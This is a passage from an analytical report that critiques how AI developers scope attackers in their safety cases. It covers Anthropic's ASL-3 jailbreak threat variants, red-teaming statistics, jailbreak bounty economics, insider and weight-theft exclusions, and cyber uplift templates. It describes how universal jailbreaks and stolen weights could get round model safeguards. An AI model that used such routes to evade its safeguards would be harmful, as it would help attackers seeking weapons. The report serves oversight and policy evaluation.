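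Anthropic deserves credit for stating the exclusion, but an experiment in the appendix to the same report gives some reason to doubt it. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans, and the group with the unguarded model scored significantly higher than the group with internet search. Someone with a better plan would still have much to do before acquiring a virus, and laboratory work may raise questions that no plan anticipates. Even so, the unguarded model improved novices' plans within two days, and Anthropic excluded short interactions of that kind.

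The second assumption is narrower than the term CBRN suggests. Anthropic says in a footnote that the new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons and that it was considering extending them to some others. Someone seeking help with a chemical weapon would mainly have faced the baseline protections of earlier models, such as refusal training. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that protection is lower for weapons it did not concentrate on.

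### Seven ways to get weeks of help

Given the two assumptions, Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker could get sustained help. It calls them threat variants and regards the first as the most likely.

| | How the attacker gets help | Why Anthropic considers the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix them quickly. Few people have a reason to look, because legitimate users can apply for an exemption. |
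| 2 | Finds a private universal jailbreak | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online. |
| 3 | Gets a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on the black market | The same applies, and every other buyer would have to keep it from Anthropic. Buying it also adds a risk of detection. |
| 4 | Abuses an exemption for trusted users | Anthropic vets these users, monitors them and watches for leaked access keys. |
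| 5 | Steals the weights | Security controls make this very hard for the vast majority of attackers. |
| 6 | Uses a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available | The theft is hard, and the thief would have to spread the copy before Anthropic noticed and had it shut down. |
| 7 | Gets significant help in some other way, such as through innocent-looking questions | The classifiers are designed to block this. |

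The reasons vary in quality. The reason given for variant 7 describes what the classifiers are meant to do but offers no evidence that they do it. The reason for variant 6 depends on shutting down a stolen copy, which may be impossible once people have it on their own machines.

For variant 1, Anthropic expects a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. An attacker with 90 days would have about 9 to 18 days, or fewer, on which one worked. How much protection this gives depends on how the attacker works. A novice who has to ask a new question after each failed experiment would be stuck most of the time. But someone who arrived with forty prepared questions could ask them all on the first day a jailbreak worked, and save follow-up questions for the next such day.

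Variants 2 to 5 become easier with skill, money or connections. A well-funded group can hire people to look for jailbreaks, outbid other buyers, or set up a company that looks like a legitimate laboratory. Anthropic calls these routes unlikely but does not specify for which attackers.

### What the red-teaming shows

Anthropic's main evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find comes from a public challenge in which red-teamers tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the report, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them, or about 1.2%, got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

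These results are good evidence about novices. People who enter jailbreaking contests presumably have more aptitude for jailbreaking than the average science graduate, and nearly all of them failed. They also had an automatic grader, which a novice would lack. It scored each answer against a list of expected details, and the successful red-teamers needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question alone. A trained chemist, though, could do much of this grading.

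Anthropic also found that jailbreaks usually made the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the average successful jailbreak contained between 59% and 75% of the expected details found in an average answer from an unguarded model. On the second question, it contained slightly more than the unguarded model's average answer, scoring 4.8 against 4.4. The comparison may understate what jailbreaks could extract, because red-teamers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. But it also makes jailbreaks look better than they were, because Anthropic averaged only the jailbroken answers that passed.

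The virus-planning trial gives a more direct measure. Participants who had the jailbreak tool did no better than those with internet search, and significantly worse than those with the unguarded model, even though technical problems had given them an extra day. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit over internet search. Anthropic warns that the result may not hold for other jailbreaks. It may also not hold for specialists, who could fill in a temperature or purification step missing from a jailbroken answer when a novice might be unable to continue. None of the published tests measured how much a jailbreak helps a trained biologist.

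The red-teamers also attacked different classifiers from the ones Anthropic released. The challenge used earlier classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The released classifiers covered biological weapons, were smaller, and had to block fewer innocent requests, and Anthropic accepts that these differences could make them less robust. It therefore ran automated tests on the version it was about to release. That version blocked 99.7% of some 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had held up for thousands of hours. These are strong results against known techniques, which matter most for variant 1, but they are much less informative about variant 2, where the attacker has found a new technique.

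### A skilled team with a private jailbreak

An attacking team might consist of two biologists and a professional jailbreaker who has found a universal jailbreak and told nobody. If the jailbreaker is as good as the four who succeeded in the challenge, finding the jailbreak may have taken little more than a working week.

Anthropic can respond quickly to a jailbreak it knows about, often completing a fix in one to ten days. In its tests, training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two. After training on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming dataset, a classifier let through 0.53% of the attacks in the second half, down from 11%. But Anthropic can't start a fix until it learns of the jailbreak, and watching public forums and black markets will not reveal one that the attackers have kept to themselves.

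Anthropic could then learn of the team's jailbreak in two main ways. Someone else may discover the same weakness and report it, or Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews conversations afterwards with slower, more powerful classifiers, may flag the team's requests. Anthropic describes this monitoring only as a potential way to identify jailbreaks in use and publishes no detection rate. A fix for another jailbreak might also block the team's.

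An attacker's budget also matters, because anyone with enough money could outbid Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak. The bounty ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculates that the top payment equals $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. Even the novice imagined by Clymer and colleagues, who has just under $30,000, might be able to offer more. Anthropic promises to watch for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than it pays, and it lists larger rewards as a possible response.

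If the small team with biologists and a professional jailbreaker succeeded, Anthropic's central claim would still hold. Anthropic calls variant 2 unlikely, not impossible, and reads the standard as requiring only significant obstacles on the most likely paths. But the success would contradict a broader statement in the launch announcement, which describes ASL-3 as a defence against both deployment and security threats that is "suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". The team is a sophisticated non-state attacker, so someone who read only the announcement would think the argument covered it.

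Limiting a safety case by method of attack also indirectly limits it to certain attackers. People who need dozens of answers over several weeks are mostly people without training, and people who depend on a public jailbreak are mostly those who cannot find or buy a private one. Together, these conditions describe the novice in the CBRN-3 threshold. A trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step meets neither condition, and the deployment report does not state whether that person is in scope. The closest it comes is acknowledging that protection is lower where a relatively small amount of guidance is enough.

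Describing the method still has a practical advantage, because a classifier that blocks a question blocks it for students and professors alike. The safeguards may therefore stop many attackers whom the argument doesn't cover, though Anthropic hasn't shown how many.

The policy covers experts under a higher threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns moderately resourced state programmes. A model reaches it if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic concluded before release that Claude Opus 4 did not need the protections of the next level, ASL-4. There is a wide gap between CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. The expert teams in the invented example, whose chance of success rose from 10% to 14%, would be too skilled to count under CBRN-3, and their improvement might be far too small for CBRN-4.

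### Who may steal the weights

For theft, Anthropic drew the limit by attacker. The Security Standard requires it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic puts activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some of its own employees and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups in scope. It puts these attackers out of scope:

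- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with newly developed attacks or through a compromised insider;
- about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws;
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it; and
- insiders compromised by a state.

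A reader can look up this list and object to it, which is a clear improvement over the deployment side. The limit falls roughly between RAND's third and fourth tiers, except that RAND's third tier includes insiders. The companion report is a little less exact. There, Anthropic excludes "nation-state attackers" and all groups at the level of an advanced persistent threat (a skilled intruder who stays hidden in a network), which could easily mean more than ten groups.

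Anthropic leaves out state programmes and the ten other groups because, it writes, further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". A reviewer can test this claim, and Anthropic did test Claude Opus 4 against its higher thresholds. But passing those tests shows only that the model would not *substantially* improve a state's weapons programme, and a smaller improvement could still be meaningful.

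The tests also miss hacking, a likely use for a model stolen by a state. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, only a promise of continuing assessment. The reason also doesn't cover a state that gains nothing from the weights but leaks them or loses them to another thief, which could lead to variant 6 in the deployment report.

Some of the new controls should hinder any attacker. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it calls this control preliminary. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them and might be noticed. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

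### The amended footnote

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new. Under version 2.1 of the policy, in force from March 2025, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed that promise to "basic" insider risk, from insiders without access to systems that process the weights.

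The term "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it in version 2.2 by access alone. An employee with access counts as sophisticated even if careless, and a gifted hacker without access counts as basic. The definitions of "basic" and "sophisticated" also overlap, because an employee who could request access but doesn't currently have it meets both.

Anthropic explains in the changelog that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft, and few employees could steal the weights. The policy also requires ASL-3 security at another threshold, for models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. In that case, the company worries mainly about sabotage by the model itself.

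If the danger depends on how many people can misuse the model, it makes sense to worry more about a jailbreak that anyone can look up than about one that a single team keeps secret. This explanation is a weaker reason for excluding insiders. One employee who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model, so the number of potential thieves doesn't limit the number of eventual users.

In its log of policy versions, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision". Critics thought the company was weakening a standard just before it had to meet it. They pointed out that outsiders do not know how many employees have access or can request it, so the exclusion might cover a handful of people or much of the technical staff. The exclusion also complicates the promise to withstand organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Requiring a second person's approval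 reduces that risk, but the policy leaves unclear whether a criminal using an insider's account is in scope.

Some critics also suspected that Anthropic had not been complying with its policy before the amendment, since it would otherwise have had little reason to change the policy. There is no public proof of this. The policy allows temporary measures that give the same level of assurance, and Anthropic may have used some.

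### The dispute over cloud providers

Habryka (2025) made a more specific accusation in November, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The Security Standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team there could get almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights. Data is extremely hard to protect on a machine the attacker physically controls, and he doubted that ordinary data centres had the necessary defences. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy.

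He thought such a theft unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, but he objected that the company had promised protection against a class of attackers and then given some of them access to the machines.

Two Anthropic employees answered Habryka online. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections apply in all cloud environments and that Anthropic had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky replied that the attack Habryka described was out of scope, and that the May amendment made this clear. He understood "insider" to include people at other organisations who have authorised access, and cited an American government definition. He also doubted that the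 cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He wrote that his main concern at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists.

Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and thought Karnofsky's reading would raise that to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky answered that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, and many more people in a data centre could have that. Karnofsky later said the attackers in scope included partner staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he did not know all the details.

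The replies leave it unclear whether Anthropic claims to withstand an attack by an executive at a cloud company. Clinton's answer suggests that the safeguards extend to the machines such a person controls, while Karnofsky's suggests that Anthropic never claimed to withstand the attack. Both may be true, but a customer would want to know which one to rely on. Habryka proposed that Anthropic write an explicit exception for major cloud providers, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky agreed to press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

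Although naming attackers did not remove the ambiguity, it let an outsider compare one entry on the list with public facts about where the models run and get an answer from the company. The deployment report has no such list, so nobody could have done the same with it.

### What readers could not check

The policy requires Anthropic to make "a compelling case" that it has sufficiently mapped out the threats and the ways an attacker could misuse the model. In its table matching each requirement to evidence, Anthropic lists the details of the threat models as "internal only". The public report is redacted, and Anthropic says the report's short summary of the threat models does not fully explain or defend them.

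The rest of the argument depends on those models, which are the source of the claims that attackers need weeks of guidance, that the chosen weapons pose most of the risk, and that variants 2 to 7 are less likely than variant 1. Anthropic names the organisations it consulted but does not say what they advised, whether they disagreed, or whether anyone asked them about trained attackers. Anthropic also withheld its account of how the deployment safeguards work on partners' systems, citing confidentiality.

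Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. They share their decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Some staff see a minimally redacted version of the report. The policy also provides for feedback from outside experts but does not require outside approval.

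Anthropic says that publishing details of the threat models might encourage people to attempt the attacks. This is a good reason to withhold the names of pathogens and the steps at which attackers tend to fail, but a much weaker reason to withhold which attackers the company considered, how much training it assumed they had, and roughly what share of the risk it attributed to each class of attacker. Anthropic had already published a list of attackers for the Security Standard, and a similar list for misuse would not teach anyone how to make a weapon.

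## What twelve developers' policies say about attackers

Anthropic withheld most of its reasoning about who might misuse Claude Opus 4, but it and other developers publish the policies that determine when a model needs safeguards. These frontier safety policies consist mostly of if-then commitments. The developer promises to apply particular safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. An attacker can appear in the "if" part, as the person the model helps, and in the "then" part, as the person the safeguards have to stop.

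Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published such a policy by 21 April 2026 and copied every phrase describing who might misuse a model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Four developers (Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) describe no attacker in either field. Anthropic describes attackers who want CBRN weapons but none who carry out cyberattacks.

The table summarizes the entries for seven developers. Zhang quoted version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, but version 3.1 replaced it four days before the survey's cut-off. The table uses the newer version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which describes these attackers almost identically. The other rows show the policies as they stood in April 2026.

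| Developer and policy date | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts; non-state actors; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors", who might want the model |
| Meta, April 2026 | Actors of low, moderate and high skill; small cells; groups with extensive resources | No attacker as such, only a comparison with expert teams |
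| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled actors (such as people with a STEM education); experts with a relevant PhD | Low-skilled and low-to-medium skilled actors; "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Magic, July 2024 | Non-experts and experts | Experts; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
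| xAI, December 2025 | None | None |

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is the only developer of the twelve to specify an attacker's skill, time and money together, and it does so only for cyberattacks. An undergraduate with $1 million to spend on computing is an unlikely attacker, but the description is specific enough for readers to dispute and testers to simulate. Magic's description of attackers seeking CBRN weapons covers everyone, because it mentions both non-experts and experts.

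Developers that explain what they mean by skill usually refer to education. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft give a level of study as an example, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, mentions someone with only introductory experience of biology. A tester can easily check participants' education when hiring them, but can't work out from it how long they should have or what they may buy.

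Meta's policy covers the widest range of attackers, from small cells with little skill to well-resourced groups of experts, but none of the phrases Zhang quotes draws a boundary between them. Its entry for cyberattacks gives a time of one month, which is how long a human expert team would need for the work the model speeds up, not how long the attacker has.

Several of the same developers promise realistic tests. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries" and account for their costs and their access to laboratories. Microsoft intends to extrapolate from the resources it uses in testing to those attackers would have, and OpenAI aims for its tests to reach the high end of what it expects attackers to get out of a model. Zhang objects that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker, so nobody can check whether a developer has kept this promise if it hasn't described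 the attacker it has in mind.

The survey covers only the wording of policies, and a developer may be more precise elsewhere. For CBRN weapons, Amazon's policy refers only to non-experts, while the Amazon-led study described earlier specified the attacker's budget and the participants' education. The policies also come mostly from companies that keep their weights private. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing comparable, even though they can't withdraw a model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it.

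### Five tries or a hundred

Zhang uses a small choice in test design, the number of tries a model gets, to show why vague descriptions matter. Models give different answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, so testers often count a task as solved if at least one of several tries succeeds, and they might allow 5 tries or 100.

The number of tries can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a workable laboratory plan on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for 5 tries and 87% for 100, and a developer could honestly report either figure.

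Which figure matters depends on how many tries the attacker can use. Generating 100 plans costs very little, but finding out which of them works is expensive. If testing a plan takes a day in a laboratory and $200 of materials (again, invented figures), 5 tries cost $1,000, while 100 tries cost $20,000 and take more than three months. Zhang's microbiology graduate, who has less than $1,000 and up to six months, would have time for 100 tries but couldn't pay for five. The novice imagined by Clymer and colleagues, who has just under $30,000, could pay for all 100.

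Both of these people might count as "low to medium resourced", so a reader who knows only that label can't tell whether the model gives the attacker a 10% or an 87% chance. The chance also depends on the field. In hacking, a program can often check within seconds whether an attempt worked, so 100 tries may be realistic even for someone with almost no money.

A developer who is unsure how many tries an attacker could make can test with the higher number. If the model fails all 100 times, the result is also reassuring about people who can manage only five tries. If it succeeds on the ninetieth, the developer still has to decide whether any plausible attacker would have tried that many times.

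Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind address a similar problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They expect that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the company's red team, and suggest compensating by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work or by loosening the safeguards during the test. This is sensible, but how much advantage the red team needs depends on the attacker. An advantage that makes up for a hobbyist's extra month of work may not make up for a professional team's extra year. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

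### OpenAI's attacker changes with the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, each tied to a different attacker. A model reaches the High level if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

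This design has an advantage over a policy with one fixed attacker, because the developer has to consider more capable people as its models improve. It also makes clear which evidence is relevant to which claim. A trial with undergraduates could show that a model has reached High but would provide almost no evidence about Critical.

It might also seem to justify a safety case limited to novices. If a model has reached High but not Critical, a developer could argue that experts gain nothing dangerous from it. That doesn't follow, because OpenAI changes the weapon as well as the attacker between the two levels:

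| | Known threat | New threat |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | High | No separate level, but a model this capable would presumably also be Critical |
| Expert | No level | Critical |

The framework has a gap in the bottom left. A model might help trained biologists make a known agent more reliably, for example by working out why an experiment keeps failing, but not help novices, who lack the laboratory skill to use the same advice. Such a model would be below both levels, so the framework would not require safeguards for it. The expert teams in the earlier invented example would be in this gap if they were making a known agent.

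Once a model reaches OpenAI's High level, it is less clear whom the safeguards have to stop. OpenAI defines the level by help to novices, but it describes the resulting harm as attacks by non-state actors, who may include trained scientists. Read literally, the policy requires safeguards that reduce the risk from all of them. A developer who tested safeguards only against novices would match the level's definition but would not address all of the harm.

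The framework is also vague about how well the safeguards must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online commentary, praises the clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to rather little. Naming an attacker doesn't solve this problem, because "robust against novices" could mean that one novice in ten gets through, or one in ten thousand.

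In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company was rewriting the framework after it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The new version will therefore need to specify whether a safety case at the High level covers novices or all non-state actors.

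### Google's argument about who can steal a model

Google's two thresholds for CBRN weapons assume the same attackers but different levels of harm. A model reaches the main threshold, a "critical capability level", if it helps low to medium resourced actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. A GovAI staff member points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google doesn't explain how the two kinds of harm differ. Google has no CBRN level for experts with substantial resources or for state programmes, so a model that helped only them would not reach either threshold.

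Google also uses this attacker to decide how well to protect the weights. Its argument, which came up earlier as a reason for treating theft and misuse separately, has three stated steps and an implied conclusion:

1. A leaked model with this capability could be highly damaging, because some CBRN threats are hard to defend against.
2. The people likely to gain most from the model have low to medium resources.
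3. Those people are unlikely to be a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's third tier, which includes criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The weights therefore don't need full protection against thieves at that level.

In favour of the argument, Google has published a reason that outsiders can test, which most developers in Zhang's survey have not done. The second and third steps are also plausible for many lone attackers, since someone who needs a chatbot to explain basic microbiology is unlikely to break into Google.

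But the conclusion doesn't follow, because whoever steals the weights need not be the one who uses them. A criminal group could steal the weights to sell them, or an activist could publish them, and people with few resources could then use a copy without safeguards. Google accepts in the first step that a leak would be dangerous, but in the third step it considers only thefts by the people who would gain most.

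How much this matters depends on the chance that a capable group steals the weights and the chance that its copy then spreads, and Google gives neither probability. In the earlier invented example, the model without safeguards led to 600 more deaths a year than the same model with them. Suppose a capable group has a 2% chance of stealing the model, and one stolen copy in four becomes public. The expected number of extra deaths is then 0.02 × 0.25 × 600, or 3 for each year the copy remains useful. If the chance of theft were 20% and the thieves always published the model, it would be 120, which is above the example's threshold of 100. Google's conclusion could still be right, but supporting it requires estimates of how often capable thieves succeed and what they do next.

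The argument also fails if capable groups gain from the model. The second step identifies who gains *most*, but others may still gain a lot. RAND's third tier includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, which might be able to both steal a model and use it to develop a weapon. In the invented example, expert teams gained proportionally less than novices, but the unguarded model added 1,000 deaths a year through expert teams and 450 through novices, compared with a world without AI.

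Some of the disagreement arises because Google doesn't define "medium". On Zhang's scale, a moderate budget runs from $50,000 to $1 million, and $1 million is also the upper limit for RAND's third tier. If Google's medium-resourced actors can spend that much, some could hire professional hackers, contrary to the argument's assumption that they have none. Insiders are a problem even if "medium" is read narrowly. An employee with no money may still belong in RAND's third tier because they already have access.

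Google seems to have accepted part of this criticism in practice. Version 3.0 recommended security in line with RAND's Security Level 2. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outside attackers who don't work for a state. These measures include background checks, dedicated teams for insider risk and exercises that simulate skilled intruders. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), the change log gives the purpose as protection against non-state actors and insiders.

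This is an improvement, but Google kept its old argument alongside the new recommendation. It says those who gain most are unlikely to have a third-tier group's ability to steal, yet it recommends extra measures against some third-tier thieves. The argument can still explain why Google stops short of Level 3, but not why it went beyond Level 2.

For cyberattacks, Google recommends the same security level for a different reason. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists hacking, so it can't claim that those who want the model couldn't steal it. Instead, it argues that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, and that stronger security would probably not be worth the harm to innovation. Google is openly accepting some risk from states, a trade-off that readers may dispute.

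None of these security levels is a fixed minimum. Google may accept weaker protection if it is at least as strong as what other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Google argues that its recommendations will have little social value unless the whole field adopts them, which is reasonable if a thief can easily steal an equivalent model from someone else. But because Google may accept weaker protection than it recommends, a customer who knows the recommended level doesn't necessarily know which thieves a particular model is protected against.

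### Attackers excluded by definition

Google and OpenAI at least mention the attackers their thresholds depend on. An author can also exclude an attacker by defining a term narrowly. The summary of *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (GovAI and co-authors, August 2026) describes its subject as "extreme misuse by non-state actors". If a safety case adopted that as its definition of extreme misuse, nothing a state programme did with the model would count. The developer could then claim that the risk of extreme misuse was low without saying that it had left states out.

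A review of technical safeguards can reasonably concentrate on non-state actors. A company's classifiers and account bans may do little against a government that can issue false identities, steal weights or train its own model. Governments also have other ways to restrain each other, including treaties, sanctions and intelligence work.

The restriction may also make international cooperation easier. Brookings, an American research institute, has published essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on whether their countries could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state actors. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Talks that also covered each government's own weapons research or hacking would presumably be much harder to start.

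These reasons justify limiting a study or a negotiation to non-state actors, but they don't show that states add little risk. A developer would need to show that before making a claim about misuse in general. The problem arises when someone cites the study in a safety case without the limit, turning "these safeguards work against non-state actors" into "these safeguards work against extreme misuse".

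Non-state attackers are also not necessarily less capable than states. A sect as well funded as Aum Shinrikyo could have more resources than a state programme with a few scientists and an ordinary laboratory. A government can also pay or shelter a group that looks independent, and the developer may never find out.

Definitions can also exclude states less obviously. Shah and colleagues define misuse as deliberately using an AI system to cause harm "against the developer's wishes". This covers a hostile intelligence service, but not harmful uses the developer has approved, such as those by a government customer. The limit is sensible for a paper about safeguards, because a developer would not build a classifier to block a use it had agreed to. But people harmed by such a use might have expected a claim about misuse to include it.

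A reviewer can find these exclusions by replacing each defined term in the top claim with its definition. "The risk of extreme misuse is acceptably low" then becomes "the risk of extreme misuse by non-state actors is acceptably low". The original claim is misleading if the developer would be uncomfortable publishing the expanded version.

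## Cyberattacks: seven ranks of attacker and the arrival of state hackers

A definition can also exclude attackers by restricting what counts as help. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer might argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It ranks attackers from complete beginners to the most powerful states, and defines uplift as raising an attacker to a higher rank. By this definition, a state in the top rank can never receive uplift.

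The paper, by researchers at GovAI and the British institute now called the AI Security Institute, appeared in November 2024. It uses the simplest kind of safety argument, "inability", in which a developer argues that a model is too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards. Developers relied largely on such arguments at the time.

| Rank | Skill | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
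| 2. Technical non-expert | Some technical expertise but little or none in security, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
| 3. Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks |
| 4. Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of experience and a specialism | Up to $1,000 | Not given |
| 5. Cybersecurity expert | Not defined | Not given | Not given |
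| 6. Moderately resourced nation state | Many specialists; includes companies that sell intrusion services | $1 million to $10 million | Several months |
| 7. Well-resourced nation state | Significant expertise in every area, plus state infrastructure | $10 million to $1 billion | Years |

The first four ranks have the same budget, and the sixth can spend at least a thousand times as much. Only the fifth lies between them, and the paper's glossary has no entry for it, so it is unclear where a criminal syndicate from RAND's third tier belongs. The scale puts companies that sell intrusion services in the same rank as moderately resourced states, so a developer who used it to exclude "states" would have to decide whether to exclude those companies too.

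### From ranks to test scores

The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to something a tester can measure:

1. The developer separates familiar kinds of attack from new kinds that AI might make possible.
2. For familiar attacks, it lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.
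3. It chooses exercises that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. It finds out how well people of each rank do on these exercises with only a search engine.
5. It tests the model, either by giving it to people or by letting it work as an agent (a program that takes actions by itself).
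6. If the model can't bring a technical non-expert up to the apprentices' score, the developer concludes that it gives no uplift in this risk model.

A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could spread faster than the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

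The developer has to test only the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model can't help with a basic attack, it is unlikely to help with a harder one. An argument about attackers with little skill can therefore support a claim about all attackers. This is reasonable for a weak model, but Goemans and colleagues point out that a state might retrain the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers don't have.

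The inference no longer works once a model can help beginners. The developer then depends on safeguards. Tests with unskilled people used to support a claim about all attackers, but now they support a claim only about unskilled ones.

### What a change of rank leaves out

Suppose technical non-experts solve 10% of the exercises with a search engine, and apprentices solve 30% (these figures are invented). If a model raises the non-experts' score to 28%, their score nearly triples, but by the template's definition they have received no uplift because they still fall short of the apprentices. The glossary isn't consistent about this, since its entry for human uplift studies treats any increase in performance as uplift.

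The definition leaves out more uplift at the top of the scale, where the ranks are further apart. A moderately resourced state counts as receiving uplift only if the model makes it as effective as a state that can spend up to $1 billion on an operation. It is hard to see how a developer would test this, because it can hire data analysts and junior security staff to measure their unaided performance, but not a leading intelligence service.

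Ranks also don't capture how often or how cheaply someone attacks. A state team might attack 30 organisations a year and get into six. If a model let the team attack 300 a year with the same success rate, it would get into 60, but its rank would stay the same. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on how AI might enable larger or more frequent attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports on people who misused its Claude models. It judges uplift in cyber operations by speed, scale and depth, all of which can increase for an attacker of any rank.

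### Models that pass the tests

A developer can make an inability argument only until its model passes the tests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks and restricted access. A developer that restricts a model because of its hacking ability can't also argue that the model lacks that ability.

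Less capable models are also a problem for the argument. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that used Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the manufacturer). Two of the operators were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company, which would make that person an apprentice at most on the template's scale. Others in the group may have had more experience, and Anthropic calls the flaws only "possible" zero-days, but the case looks like uplift even in the template's narrow sense.

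### The espionage campaign of September 2025

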